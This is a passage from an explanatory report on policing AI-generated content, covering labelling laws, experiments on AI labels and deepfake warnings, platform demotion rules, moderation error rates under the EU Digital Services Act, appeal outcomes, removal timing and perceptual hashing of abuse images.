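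China's rules for platforms are the most demanding. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require a platform to check an uploaded file's metadata for a hidden label and, if it finds one, to tell viewers that the content is AI-made. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform must mark it as possibly AI-made. If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected of being AI-made. This last requirement covers material from tools that don't label their output. It also means that AI detectors' errors will lead to wrong labels, though wrongly labelling a post as suspected does less damage than wrongly removing it.

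From January 2027, California will bar model-hosting sites from knowingly making available a generator that does not place the required disclosures in its output, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* lists a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Of the Californian, European and Chinese rules described here, this is the only one that directly affects the supply of open-weight models, and it could make unmarked generators harder for casual users to find. However, a user can still download a compliant model and disable the marking. SB 1000 requires a developer to act when it knows that an identifiable licensee has done this, but does not require it to check. A hosting rule also does not affect older models that people have already downloaded.

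## Do labels and reduced reach lower the harm?

Recognising an AI-made post prevents harm only if the platform then changes what people see, believe or do. The platform can label the post or show it to fewer people. Most of the new laws rely on labels, which researchers have tested in randomised experiments. A plain "AI-generated" label makes people slightly less likely to believe a misleading picture, but has little measurable effect on whether they would share it. There is much less evidence on reduced reach, and most of it comes from the platforms.

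### Belief, sharing and persuasion

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. The post carried either no label or one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task to take their minds off the label, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

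In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, which is a small shift. If 50% of the people who saw the post without a label were above some level of belief, about 44% of those who saw the label would be. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "False" by 0.23. In the second experiment, one label said that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people. It lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, which would reduce the 50% to about 37%.

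The plain AI label had even less effect on sharing. Intended sharing fell by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither drop was statistically significant. Labels that didn't mention AI, such as "Manipulated" and "False", did reduce intended sharing in the first experiment. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people also share posts because they are entertaining or personally relevant, so they may still share a picture they doubt. These figures reflect what people said they would do, and they may behave differently in a real feed.

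*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) measured belief in a way that is easier to translate into harm. The study asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States whether they believed the claims in 24 posts. People rejected false claims that came with an AI-made image 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it did not. The label cut mistaken belief from 17.9% to 15.1%, or by about one-sixth. If a platform labelled only a third of such posts, as the platforms in Indicator's first audit did, mistaken belief would fall by about 5%.

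That estimate could be too low or too high for a real feed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants to look for false claims, so most of them were probably suspicious already. Someone scrolling absent-mindedly may benefit more from a label, but is also more likely to overlook it.

Labeling a message as AI-generated does not seem to make it less persuasive when it persuades by argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups.

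This difference makes sense. A photograph of an explosion is persuasive because people assume a camera was there, and the label removes that assumption. Learning who wrote an argument for paying athletes doesn't change how good the argument is. Text labels can still affect whether readers trust a factual report. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested an article on a representative sample of British adults and found that the label made it seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

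### People who know a video is fake still use it

A warning that viewers cannot miss reduces a deepfake's influence more than a small label does, but much of that influence remains. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made their own videos for the three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first two, a fictional local official appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake, and others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

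| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, deepfake | not tested | not tested | 53.3% |
| Experiment 2, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Experiment 2, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Experiment 3, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Experiment 3, real recording | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

Experiment 2 also had a control group, who watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. About 10% of them judged the official guilty because of the video. The deepfake raised that share by about 76 percentage points without a warning and 37 with the specific warning, so the warning removed roughly half of the video's influence. But only 34 people saw that warning with the deepfake, so the true rate behind the table's 47.1% could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 65%.

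Some participants may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. Between 45% and 54% of them, depending on the experiment, still used its content to conclude that the person was guilty.

This does not prove that half of all viewers will believe a video they know to be fake. The official was fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond what was in the video. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story they had to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out such explanations.

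*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. Whether viewers believe the fake matters even less with intimate deepfakes, because a picture will still humiliate a woman when her colleagues know it is fake.

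### Effects on the posts without labels

Labels also change how people judge unlabelled posts, because viewers may infer that a post without a warning has passed a check. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that the effect persists even after experimenters explain the labelling policy to participants.

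That research concerned fact-checkers' warnings, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues found much the same with AI labels. Their 24 posts covered every combination of true and false claims with human-made and AI-made images. They compared people who saw no labels with two groups who did, one of which saw a third of the posts mislabelled. The people who saw labels were:

- better at rejecting false claims with AI-made images
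- worse at rejecting false claims with human-made images
- worse at accepting true claims with AI-made images
- about the same at accepting true claims with human-made images

The pattern suggests that participants took the label to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true". Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels, with average scores of 0.41 and 0.47 on a standard measure where zero means guessing. The difference is only just statistically significant.

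Treating an AI label as a sign that a claim is false works well if nearly all realistic AI images in a feed accompany false claims, but badly if news sites and small businesses routinely use AI to illustrate true ones. The experiment gave each combination of claim and image equal weight, which no real feed does. As AI illustrations become more common, the label will be a less reliable sign of a false claim.

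Incomplete labelling makes the implied truth effect more dangerous. A fraudster's picture made with a downloaded model gets no label, and may seem more credible because honest users' AI pictures have one. Wrong labels also do damage, and could help a politician whose misconduct was caught on video. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, falsely warning people that a real recording was a deepfake cut the share who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%.

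Readers also tend to overestimate how much of the work AI did. Altay and Gilardi found in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* that people in the US and UK doubted labelled headlines, even when these were true or human-made, because they assumed the articles were fully automated. Meta had a similar problem with photographs after it began labelling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024. The label soon appeared on pictures with only minor AI edits, which surprised the people who had posted them. According to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, the company changed the wording to "AI info". The new wording is fairer to photographers, but gives viewers even less reason to think that a post is deceptive.

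### The case for labelling anyway

Supporters of labels can reply that a small drop in sharing can greatly reduce a post's total audience as it spreads. Suppose each person who sees a fake picture brings it an average of 0.9 new viewers by sharing it. Then 1,000 initial viewers lead to 10,000 views in total, because the successive rounds add up to 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9). If a label cut sharing by 5%, the 0.9 would become 0.855 and the total would fall by 31%, to about 6,900.

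Wittenberg and colleagues did not detect a drop in sharing from the plain AI label, but their experiments can't rule out a drop of this size. The argument is stronger for labels that warn of deception, which had clearer effects on sharing in their first experiment. To use those labels, a platform has to judge whether a post misleads people. The argument is weaker where most of the audience comes from recommendation software rather than sharing.

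The other reply is that labels help people besides the ordinary viewer. If a label shows which tool made a picture and when, a journalist can expose a fake faster, and a victim or regulator can start tracing whoever made it. A bare "AI-generated" label gives almost none of this information. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) quotes WITNESS, which wants labels to record where content came from and what people have done to it. The benefit to these people is the better argument for provenance rules, but the experiments on viewers' reactions do not measure it.

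### Showing the post to fewer people

A platform can reduce a post's reach without changing anyone's mind. On 2 December 2026, Meta adopted a rule that reduces the reach of realistic AI content its users fail to label. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that the rule took effect immediately and added photorealistic still images to an existing labelling requirement for realistic video and audio. Cartoons, other obviously stylised material and minor AI edits are exempt.

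When Meta detects an unlabelled post that needs a label, it stops recommending the post and notifies the person who made it. The post becomes eligible for recommendation again if that person adds the label or asks for a review and wins. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Meta will also stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Instagram had already introduced a similar arrangement for profiles of AI-generated people, as Marketing-Interactive reported.

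The notice and the review make mistakes less harmful. If Meta misclassifies a photographer's real picture, the post stays up, existing followers can still see it, and the photographer can seek a review to have it recommended again. A wrongly removed post would reach no one until the mistake was corrected.

But the rule targets non-disclosure, and a post can be harmful with or without a label. Meta says that labelling a post will not reduce its reach, so someone who labels a misleading AI video keeps the full audience, and viewers get only the modest protection of the label. Honest creators have good reason to comply, but a fraudster risks little by leaving the label off, particularly if the account is easy to replace.

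The rule's effect also depends on detection. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that Instagram acknowledges its automated systems miss some AI posts. In Indicator's March audit, Instagram labelled only 14% of the AI posts. If it now detected 14% of unlabelled AI posts as soon as they appeared, and recommendations supplied 60% of those posts' views, the rule would remove about 8% of the views of unlabelled AI posts. The 60% is illustrative, and Meta may have improved its detection since March, but the rule can't do much until Instagram detects far more of the AI posts people upload.

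Other platforms rely more on disclosure. YouTube and TikTok require users to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead viewers, and usually label what people make with the platforms' own tools. Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied the written policies of 40 social platforms in 2025 and found that 27 explicitly addressed AI-generated content, of which 25 said they applied their existing rules to it. In July 2026, Substack gave readers a Pangram detector to check posts and comments themselves.

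### LinkedIn's 40%

LinkedIn had offered AI writing tools for years, but in May 2026 it announced that it would discourage AI content, 404 Media reports. On 30 July, it added a button that lets members flag a post that "seems like AI slop", meaning low-quality or careless AI content. It also said it would replace a tool that rewrote members' posts with one that only proofreads them.

Stuff quotes a LinkedIn post in which Hari Srinivasan, the company's chief product officer, reported "40% less views on what we classify as AI slop" than a few weeks earlier. Headlines in August described this more broadly as a 40% cut in AI slop. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports more than a million clicks in the button's first two weeks.

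LinkedIn's reported drop in AI slop is weak evidence about harm, though the drop may well be real and members may like their feeds better for it. The company decides what to classify as slop, and Srinivasan acknowledged in the post announcing the button (quoted in Fortune, 2026) that slop is hard to define and that the definition changes. If the classifier changed between the two measurements, they did not count the same thing. LinkedIn also changed several things at once and has described no comparison group, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop came from demotion. Kitson (2026), in *LinkedIn says it has reduced AI slop by 40%*, notes that the company keeps secret how members' reports affect a post's distribution.

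Reducing views also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of posts. Jacobs points out in *People have clicked the "Seems like AI slop" button on LinkedIn* that LinkedIn has not said whether the total volume of AI content is falling. People who post slop may be uploading as much as before, or moving it to another site.

Above all, most slop is not misuse. Suppose members see slop 1,000,000 times a day, and 5,000 of those views are of fake job offers. LinkedIn could cut the total to 600,000 by demoting dull motivational essays without removing any of the 5,000. A well-written fake job offer might not count as slop, and a scammer can profit from only a few victims. LinkedIn could test whether demotion prevents fraud by keeping the old ranking for a random sample of members and comparing the share of each group that loses money to scams.

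## How often does automated moderation miss harmful posts or remove lawful ones?

The largest platforms report that their automated systems are right 86% to 99.8% of the time when they act against content. Their estimates of how much harmful material these systems catch range from 0.15% to 99.96%, which is too wide a range to reflect real differences in quality. Independent reviewers find more mistakes, but they mostly see cases that were already disputed. Nearly all of this evidence concerns moderation in general, because platforms rarely record whether AI made the post they acted on.

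### Setting the thresholds

Platforms typically set two thresholds for a classifier's score. Software automatically removes posts above the upper threshold, human reviewers check posts between the two, and posts below the lower threshold stay up unless a user reports them. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how this might work with the same mix as in the earlier example, 1,000 harmful posts in 1,000,000.

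| Classifier's score | What happens | Harmful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | Automatic removal | 400 | 20 |
| 0.60 to 0.95 | Human review | 350 | 1,650 |
| Below 0.60 | No action | 250 | 997,330 |

Automatic removal on its own has a precision of 95% (400 of 420 removals) and a recall of 40%. If the platform dismissed its reviewers and automatically removed everything that scored 0.60 or more, recall would rise to 75%, but precision would fall to 31% because the platform would delete another 1,650 harmless posts to remove 350 more harmful ones. With a higher upper threshold, the platform would automatically remove fewer harmless posts but also fewer harmful ones.

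Reviewers reduce this trade-off because they use information that the score lacks. If they judge 90% of the posts in the middle band correctly, they remove 315 of the 350 harmful posts and 165 of the 1,650 harmless ones, which brings the whole system to a recall of about 72% and a precision of 79%. Reviewing the 2,000 posts also costs money.

Choosing a threshold therefore means trading off wrongful removals against missed harmful posts. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, describe this trade-off in terms of European fundamental rights, since each wrongful removal interferes with someone's freedom of expression and each missed piece of illegal hate speech leaves its targets exposed to discrimination. Outsiders can't see how a platform has balanced these errors unless it publishes both precision and recall.

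### How a filter can be 95% accurate and miss most of what it looks for

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it doesn't define accuracy. Taken literally, accuracy is the share of all items that a system handles correctly, including the harmless posts it leaves alone.

Wei and colleagues show how misleading accuracy can be. They built a crude filter that deletes comments containing any of ten telltale words, and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which about 100,000 were toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, about 33,000 of them toxic. It therefore missed two-thirds of the toxic comments (33% recall), and about four in ten of its removals were mistakes (58% precision). Its accuracy was still nearly 95%, but a filter that removed nothing would have been 94%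 accurate, because 94% of the comments were not toxic.

Since July 2025, the European Commission's reporting templates have included precision and recall as well as accuracy. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports in the new format, which cover the second half of 2025. The platforms reported the first three columns of figures below, and the last column is calculated from those three.

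| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of harmful items that the figures imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | about 7% |
| YouTube, adverts | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | about 74% |
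| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | no possible value |

The last column suggests that these figures don't measure the same thing on every platform, so Facebook's miss rate of 48% and TikTok's of 6% may not be comparable. For every 1,000 harmful items, TikTok's recall of 93.8% means 62 misses and its precision of 97.6% means about 23 wrongful flags, or 85 errors in all. Its accuracy of 91.8% means 82 errors for every 1,000 items of any kind. Both error rates can be true of the same set of items only if about 96% of the set was harmful (82 ÷ 85).

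The 96% violation rate in TikTok's figures is too high to describe all its videos. TikTok probably tested its systems on posts that had already attracted attention, such as those that its software had flagged or users had reported, and X and Pinterest may have done something similar. Such a set would omit harmful videos that nobody noticed, so TikTok's 93.8% is probably not the share of all harmful videos that it catches. Facebook and Instagram seem to have used a sample closer to ordinary content, in which violations are rare, so their lower recall may reflect a harder test rather than worse software.

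No mixture of harmful and harmless items could produce all three of Snapchat's figures, so Snapchat must have calculated them on different data or averaged them differently. Other platforms may also have averaged across countries or languages. The last column is therefore a check on whether the figures are comparable and doesn't measure how much of each platform's content is harmful.

YouTube's recall for user content is the oddest number in the table. Taken literally, it means YouTube's software caught 150 of every 100,000 harmful items. A system that never flagged anything would have had almost exactly the same accuracy, 98.9%. YouTube also reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content in the EU during those six months. If software took all of them, with the reported precision and recall, Europeans must have uploaded some 17 billion violating items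 in that time, or about 36 for each monthly user. An unusual definition or a reporting error is far more likely. Trujillo and colleagues list the recall figure without explaining it.

### Why recall is so hard to pin down

A platform can easily estimate precision by having people check a random sample of its removals. To estimate recall, it also has to find harmful posts it missed, which are scattered among everything it left up. If one in 1,000 of the remaining posts is harmful, people would have to label about 96,000 randomly chosen posts to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its true value.

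A classifier can reduce the amount of labelling needed by sorting posts into groups by score, so that people label more posts from the groups where the answer is least certain. In tests by Wei and colleagues, this saved up to half of the labelling. People still have to make the final judgements, because an estimate that relies only on a classifier will contain the classifier's mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says that the company is using AI to help measure how common violating content is. Whether those measurements can be trusted will depend on how many of the AI's judgements people check.

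Meta has disclosed more about wrongful removals. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gives a worldwide precision of more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. These figures are lower than the 96% and 97% in the European filings, perhaps because those cover only automated systems. Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced. People produced hundreds of billions of items in the quarter, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items.

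Facebook reported about 172 million own-initiative actions in Europe under its terms and conditions in the second half of 2025. If 4% of them were wrong, as its reported precision implies, that is nearly 7 million mistakes. Many of these would have restricted accounts rather than posts, since accounts make up more than three-quarters of the actions that Meta files in the EU's public database.

### What appeals reveal

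Users in the EU can appeal to a platform when it removes their post or account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions since the Digital Services Act took effect, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them.

Even if 30% of appeals succeed, the share of all removals that were wrong may be much lower, because people choose which decisions to contest. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 50,000 (5%) of them wrongly. If 20% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 2.5% of the others do, the platform receives 33,750 appeals, of which 10,000, or about 30%, deserve to succeed.

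In the same example, 40,000 people with good cases never appeal, so a count of reversals also understates the number of mistakes. In the actual data, the eight largest social platforms filed 630 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025. At that pace, they would file about 2.5 billion in two years, and the 50 million reversals would be about 2% of them. The comparison is rough because the reversals also cover other platforms. But 2% is well below Meta's estimate that one removal in ten is wrong, as one would expect if most people don't appeal.

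Users can also challenge a platform's decision through an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. The Centre assesses whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of these cases.

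| Disputed decision | Cases reviewed | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removing content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Leaving content up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspending an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

These cases are even less like a random sample. Three civil society organisations that campaign against hate speech or monitor it brought more than 1,000 of the disputes about content left up, partly to build data sets of platforms' failures. About two-thirds of the reviewed disputes of this type concerned hate speech, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 70% of those, compared with about 48% for all other subjects together. The 63% therefore depends heavily on who complained and about what, and it does not measure the share of harmful posts that platforms miss.

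The disputes about content left up show that software isn't the only weak point. In these cases, someone had already reported the post and the platform had decided to keep it. A better classifier would not fix that if the reviewers or their rules are at fault.

The Centre decided another 7,378 cases in the user's favour by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Most concerned suspended accounts. These decisions are evidence of poor co-operation rather than of who was right, so adding them to the reviewed cases would raise the overturn rate from 59% to a meaningless 88%.

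Winning a dispute may not change anything, because platforms don't have to follow the Centre's decisions. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases and knows of only a few that the platforms carried out.

### Who bears the errors

Speakers of smaller languages probably get worse protection. The Slovak organisation digiQ submitted hate speech to the Centre, nearly all of it in Slovak, that the platforms' filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed. The Centre overturned the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed, compared with 64% for the Polish organisation NEVER AGAIN. Both organisations picked their cases, so the difference may not mean much.

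Such gaps have a plausible technical cause. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) point to "low-resource languages", which appear so little online that developers have little text to train a classifier on. They analysed 439 million moderation decisions in the EU's public database and found that platforms applied 99% of them uniformly across the whole region. But the database does not record a post's language, so nobody can use it to compare errors in Slovak and German.

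The new reports should fill this gap, because the templates include accuracy, precision and recall for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. Country figures are a poor substitute because they combine languages, so errors on a Hungarian speaker's posts in Slovakia would be counted in the Slovak average.

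Removal rates also vary by language. Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025) reports that in the study of news and entertainment pages by Laura Edelson's team, Facebook removed 0.7% of the English posts, 0.5% of the Russian ones and 0.2% of the Ukrainian ones. Ukrainian pages may have posted less spam, or Facebook may have been worse at finding it. Separating these explanations would require an independent count of the posts that broke the rules.

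Wrongful removals heavily affect people who discuss a forbidden subject for a good reason. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* describes how platforms restrict advice meant to make drug use less dangerous, and reports researchers' concern that moderation also silences supportive conversations about self-harm. Such posts contain much the same words and pictures as the posts the rules are meant to stop, so a filter that looks for drug names will flag both drug sales and safety advice.

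Appeals Centre Europe's cases fit this explanation. Among disputed removals, it disagreed with platforms most often over restricted goods and services, which include drugs, overturning 65 of 100 decisions. It also overturned nearly half of the disputed removals for nudity. In one of these cases, Meta had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude from Facebook even though the nipples were blurred, as its rules require. The photographer complained in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

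The amount of over-removal also depends on the standard, since a critic who thinks platforms should remove only illegal speech will count far more of it than one who accepts their right to set rules. Truong and colleagues cite data on comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube pages in Germany, France and Sweden during two weeks in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of these comments were legal, depending on the country and platform. But the people who posted them may have deleted some, and a legal comment can still be spam or break a site's rules on insults. According to the European Commission, platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content that someone had reported as illegal.

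### How quickly a removal has to come

How much exposure a removal can still prevent depends on the post's half-life, the time it takes to collect half of all the reactions it will ever get. In 2023, Schneider and Rizoiu, in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, quoted these estimates for posts in general:

| Platform | Half-life of a post |
|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | 24 minutes |
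| Facebook | 105 minutes |
| Instagram | 20 hours |
| LinkedIn | 24 hours |
| YouTube | 8.8 days |
| Pinterest | 3.75 months |

A one-day delay therefore allows most of the harm on Twitter but very little on Pinterest. For illegal content, Truong and colleagues estimated an average delay of 31 days on Facebook, which is more than 400 half-lives, and 286 days on YouTube, which is about 32.

Schneider and Rizoiu modelled what happens if platforms remove harmful posts 24 hours after they appear. In their model, harmful posts spread like an infectious disease. Each post directly causes an average of *n* more harmful posts, each of those causes *n* more, and so on. If *n* is below 1, the chain dies out, and the total number of posts, including the first, averages 1 ÷ (1 − *n*). Removing each post after 24 hours prevents the posts it would have caused later, which lowers *n*.

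They fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022 with either of two hashtags linked to contentious material. For #climatescam, a typical value of *n* was 0.75, so one post led to a total of four. Removal at 24 hours lowers *n* to about 0.65 and cuts the total by 29%, to about 2.8. For #americafirst, *n* was 0.44. Removal lowers it to about 0.35 and cuts the total by 13%, from 1.79 to 1.55.

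The more contagious topic benefits more from removal, although its posts had a shorter half-life (7 minutes, compared with 14). Removing a post also prevents the posts it would have led to, and a more contagious topic produces more of these. Schneider and Rizoiu conclude that human reviewers should concentrate on the most viral material, where removal within a day can still avert more than half of the harm.

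In the model, removing a post after a day still has an effect, even though half of the reactions arrive within minutes, because the model assumes that interest falls quickly at first and then fades very slowly. The Facebook data support this assumption. The median post collected half of its engagement in three hours, but posts had collected only 83.5% after 48 hours. If interest had kept halving every three hours, posts would have collected nearly all of their engagement by then.

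The model includes the optimistic assumption that platforms find every harmful post in the chain and remove it on time. It also uses two hashtags as proxies for harmful content, though many of the tweets were presumably lawful opinion.

Other models give higher figures for comparable or shorter delays. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, a simulation of viral topics on Twitter, stopping a topic completely after 30 minutes cut the total number of posts by 94%, and stopping it after four hours cut it by 56%. Truong and colleagues found that removing posts after an average delay of one day cut views by 60%, at least twice the effect that Schneider and Rizoiu found. Much of the gap may be due to how the delay was modeled. Truong and colleagues removed posts at random, so 22% of illegal posts were gone within six hours and 39% within twelve, while every post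 in Schneider and Rizoiu's model survived the full 24 hours.

Field data suggest that actual removals achieve less than most of these simulations. Edelson and colleagues estimated that Facebook's removals prevented only 24–30% of the engagement that the removed posts would otherwise have received. If Facebook's recall of 52% applied to the same kind of material, its screening would prevent roughly 12–16% of the engagement with all harmful posts. This figure combines two datasets and is probably too low. The researchers checked English pages every six hours, so they could have missed posts that Facebook removed sooner, and their data would not include posts blocked at upload.

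Removing posts late can have almost no effect. Facebook began removing older posts nearly a week after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* estimates that this prevented less than 1% of the engagement those posts would still have received. Platforms also don't seem to act faster when more is at stake. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion moderation actions around the European Parliament elections of June 2024 and found no meaningful change in their number or timing, though flaws in the database could have hidden one.

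Delays also depend on the type of violation. Truong and colleagues estimated that TikTok's average delay was one day for content that endangers children, four days for harassment, ten for hate speech and 54 for fraud. Fraud may take longer because a scam can look like an ordinary advert until someone loses money.

Platforms could act faster by letting software decide more cases. Papaevangelou and Votta found that automated decisions tend to come sooner after posting than manual ones. But platforms would then remove more posts on the score alone, which lowers precision, as the threshold example showed. Legal deadlines, such as the 48-hour limit for intimate images in US law, also put pressure on platforms to act quickly. France passed a law in 2020 with a 24-hour deadline for hateful content, but the Constitutional Council struck it down because platforms would have had to judge legality themselves,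 with no time to wait for a court.

Such deadlines also do little to shorten the longest delays, which occur before anyone notifies the platform. Truong and colleagues recommend immediate removal only in obvious cases. For doubtful ones, they suggest reducing a post's reach until a reviewer decides.

A platform can also prevent far more exposure by first checking the posts that are about to spread widely, instead of checking all posts in the order they arrive. In the Facebook study, the top 1% of English posts received 58% of all engagement.

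### What this implies for AI-made posts

None of these error rates is specific to AI-made content. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok never marked an item as synthetic media in the EU's public database in the second half of 2025. X applied the mark to almost all of its roughly 218,000 statements and marked only a few dozen as text, which is implausible for a service that is mostly text. Researchers can't calculate recall or precision for AI-made posts from records like these.

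Some such posts get through moderation. In March 2026, a media organisation complained to Appeals Centre Europe about a TikTok video that gave a real newsreader an artificial voice and matching lip movements to mislead viewers about the war in Ukraine. The Centre decided that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content. The video was still online in mid-April.

The general figures are a reasonable first guess for some kinds of AI-generated content. A classifier that checks messages for racial slurs or fake investment offers should do about as well whether a person or a language model wrote them, unless the model helps the writer avoid familiar phrases. The general figures are probably too optimistic for newly generated images, because part of a platform's overall success comes from recognising copies of files already on a list.

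AI can also make moderation worse simply by increasing the number of harmful posts. Suppose it doubles them from 1,000 to 2,000 in the threshold example, and the classifier works as well as before. Automatic removal now catches 800 harmful posts instead of 400, with the same 20 mistakes, so its precision rises from 95% to 98%. But 500 harmful posts now score too low for review, up from 250, so the platform could truthfully report that its automatic removals had become more precise while its users saw twice as much harmful material. The middle band also grows from 2,000 posts to 2,350, so unless the platform hires more reviewers, 350 of them will wait or go unread.

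## Does screening stop AI-made sexual abuse images and intimate deepfakes?

Screening is good at stopping copies of abuse images that someone has already identified, but much worse at stopping newly generated ones. Platforms mostly wait for victims to report intimate deepfakes of adults, because software can detect nudity but not whether the person consented. Since May 2026, US law has given platforms 48 hours to act on such a report, but there is no good data yet on whether they do.

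### Recognising a copy

The hash in a C2PA record changes completely if anyone alters the picture. A platform looking for copies of abuse images needs the opposite, a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the file. This kind of fingerprint is a *perceptual hash*. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ both produce one. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Facebook's software, outlines how PDQ works:

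1. The software shrinks the picture by averaging small patches, which gets rid of fine detail.
2. It describes the shrunken picture as a mixture of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, using a method called the discrete cosine transform. This gives a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, one for the strength of each pattern.
3. It finds the median of these 256 numbers, then writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

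The result is a string of 256 bits. Compressing the picture changes the numbers slightly, so only bits whose numbers were close to the median are likely to flip.

To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their bits differ, called the Hamming distance. Two unrelated pictures differ at about 128 positions, as they would if their bits were random. PDQ's developers consider a distance of 30 or less a confident match. If the bits really were random, two unrelated pictures would come that close about once in 10³⁸ comparisons. Real pictures resemble each other more than random bits do, so false matches are more common than that, but they should still be very rare at this distance.

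A heavily cropped copy might differ from the original at 80 positions, and a platform with a threshold of 30 would miss it. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more innocent pictures. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) used a threshold equivalent to about 83 positions in its experiments, and 1% of harmless pictures matched something on the list. At that rate, a platform would wrongly match 10,000 of every million harmless uploads, so it would want a stricter threshold. To choose one, engineers need to know how much unrelated pictures usually differ and how much an edited copy differs from its original. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) measured both at a scale of a million images, using PDQ, Apple's NeuralHash and an older method called pHash, with seven kinds of altered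 copy.

False matches also become more common as the list grows, because the software compares each upload with every fingerprint on it. If each comparison had a one-in-a-trillion chance of a false match, a list of 12 million fingerprints would falsely match about 12 of every million harmless uploads. A large platform would still need people to check matches before it reported anyone to the police.

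### One finding, many services

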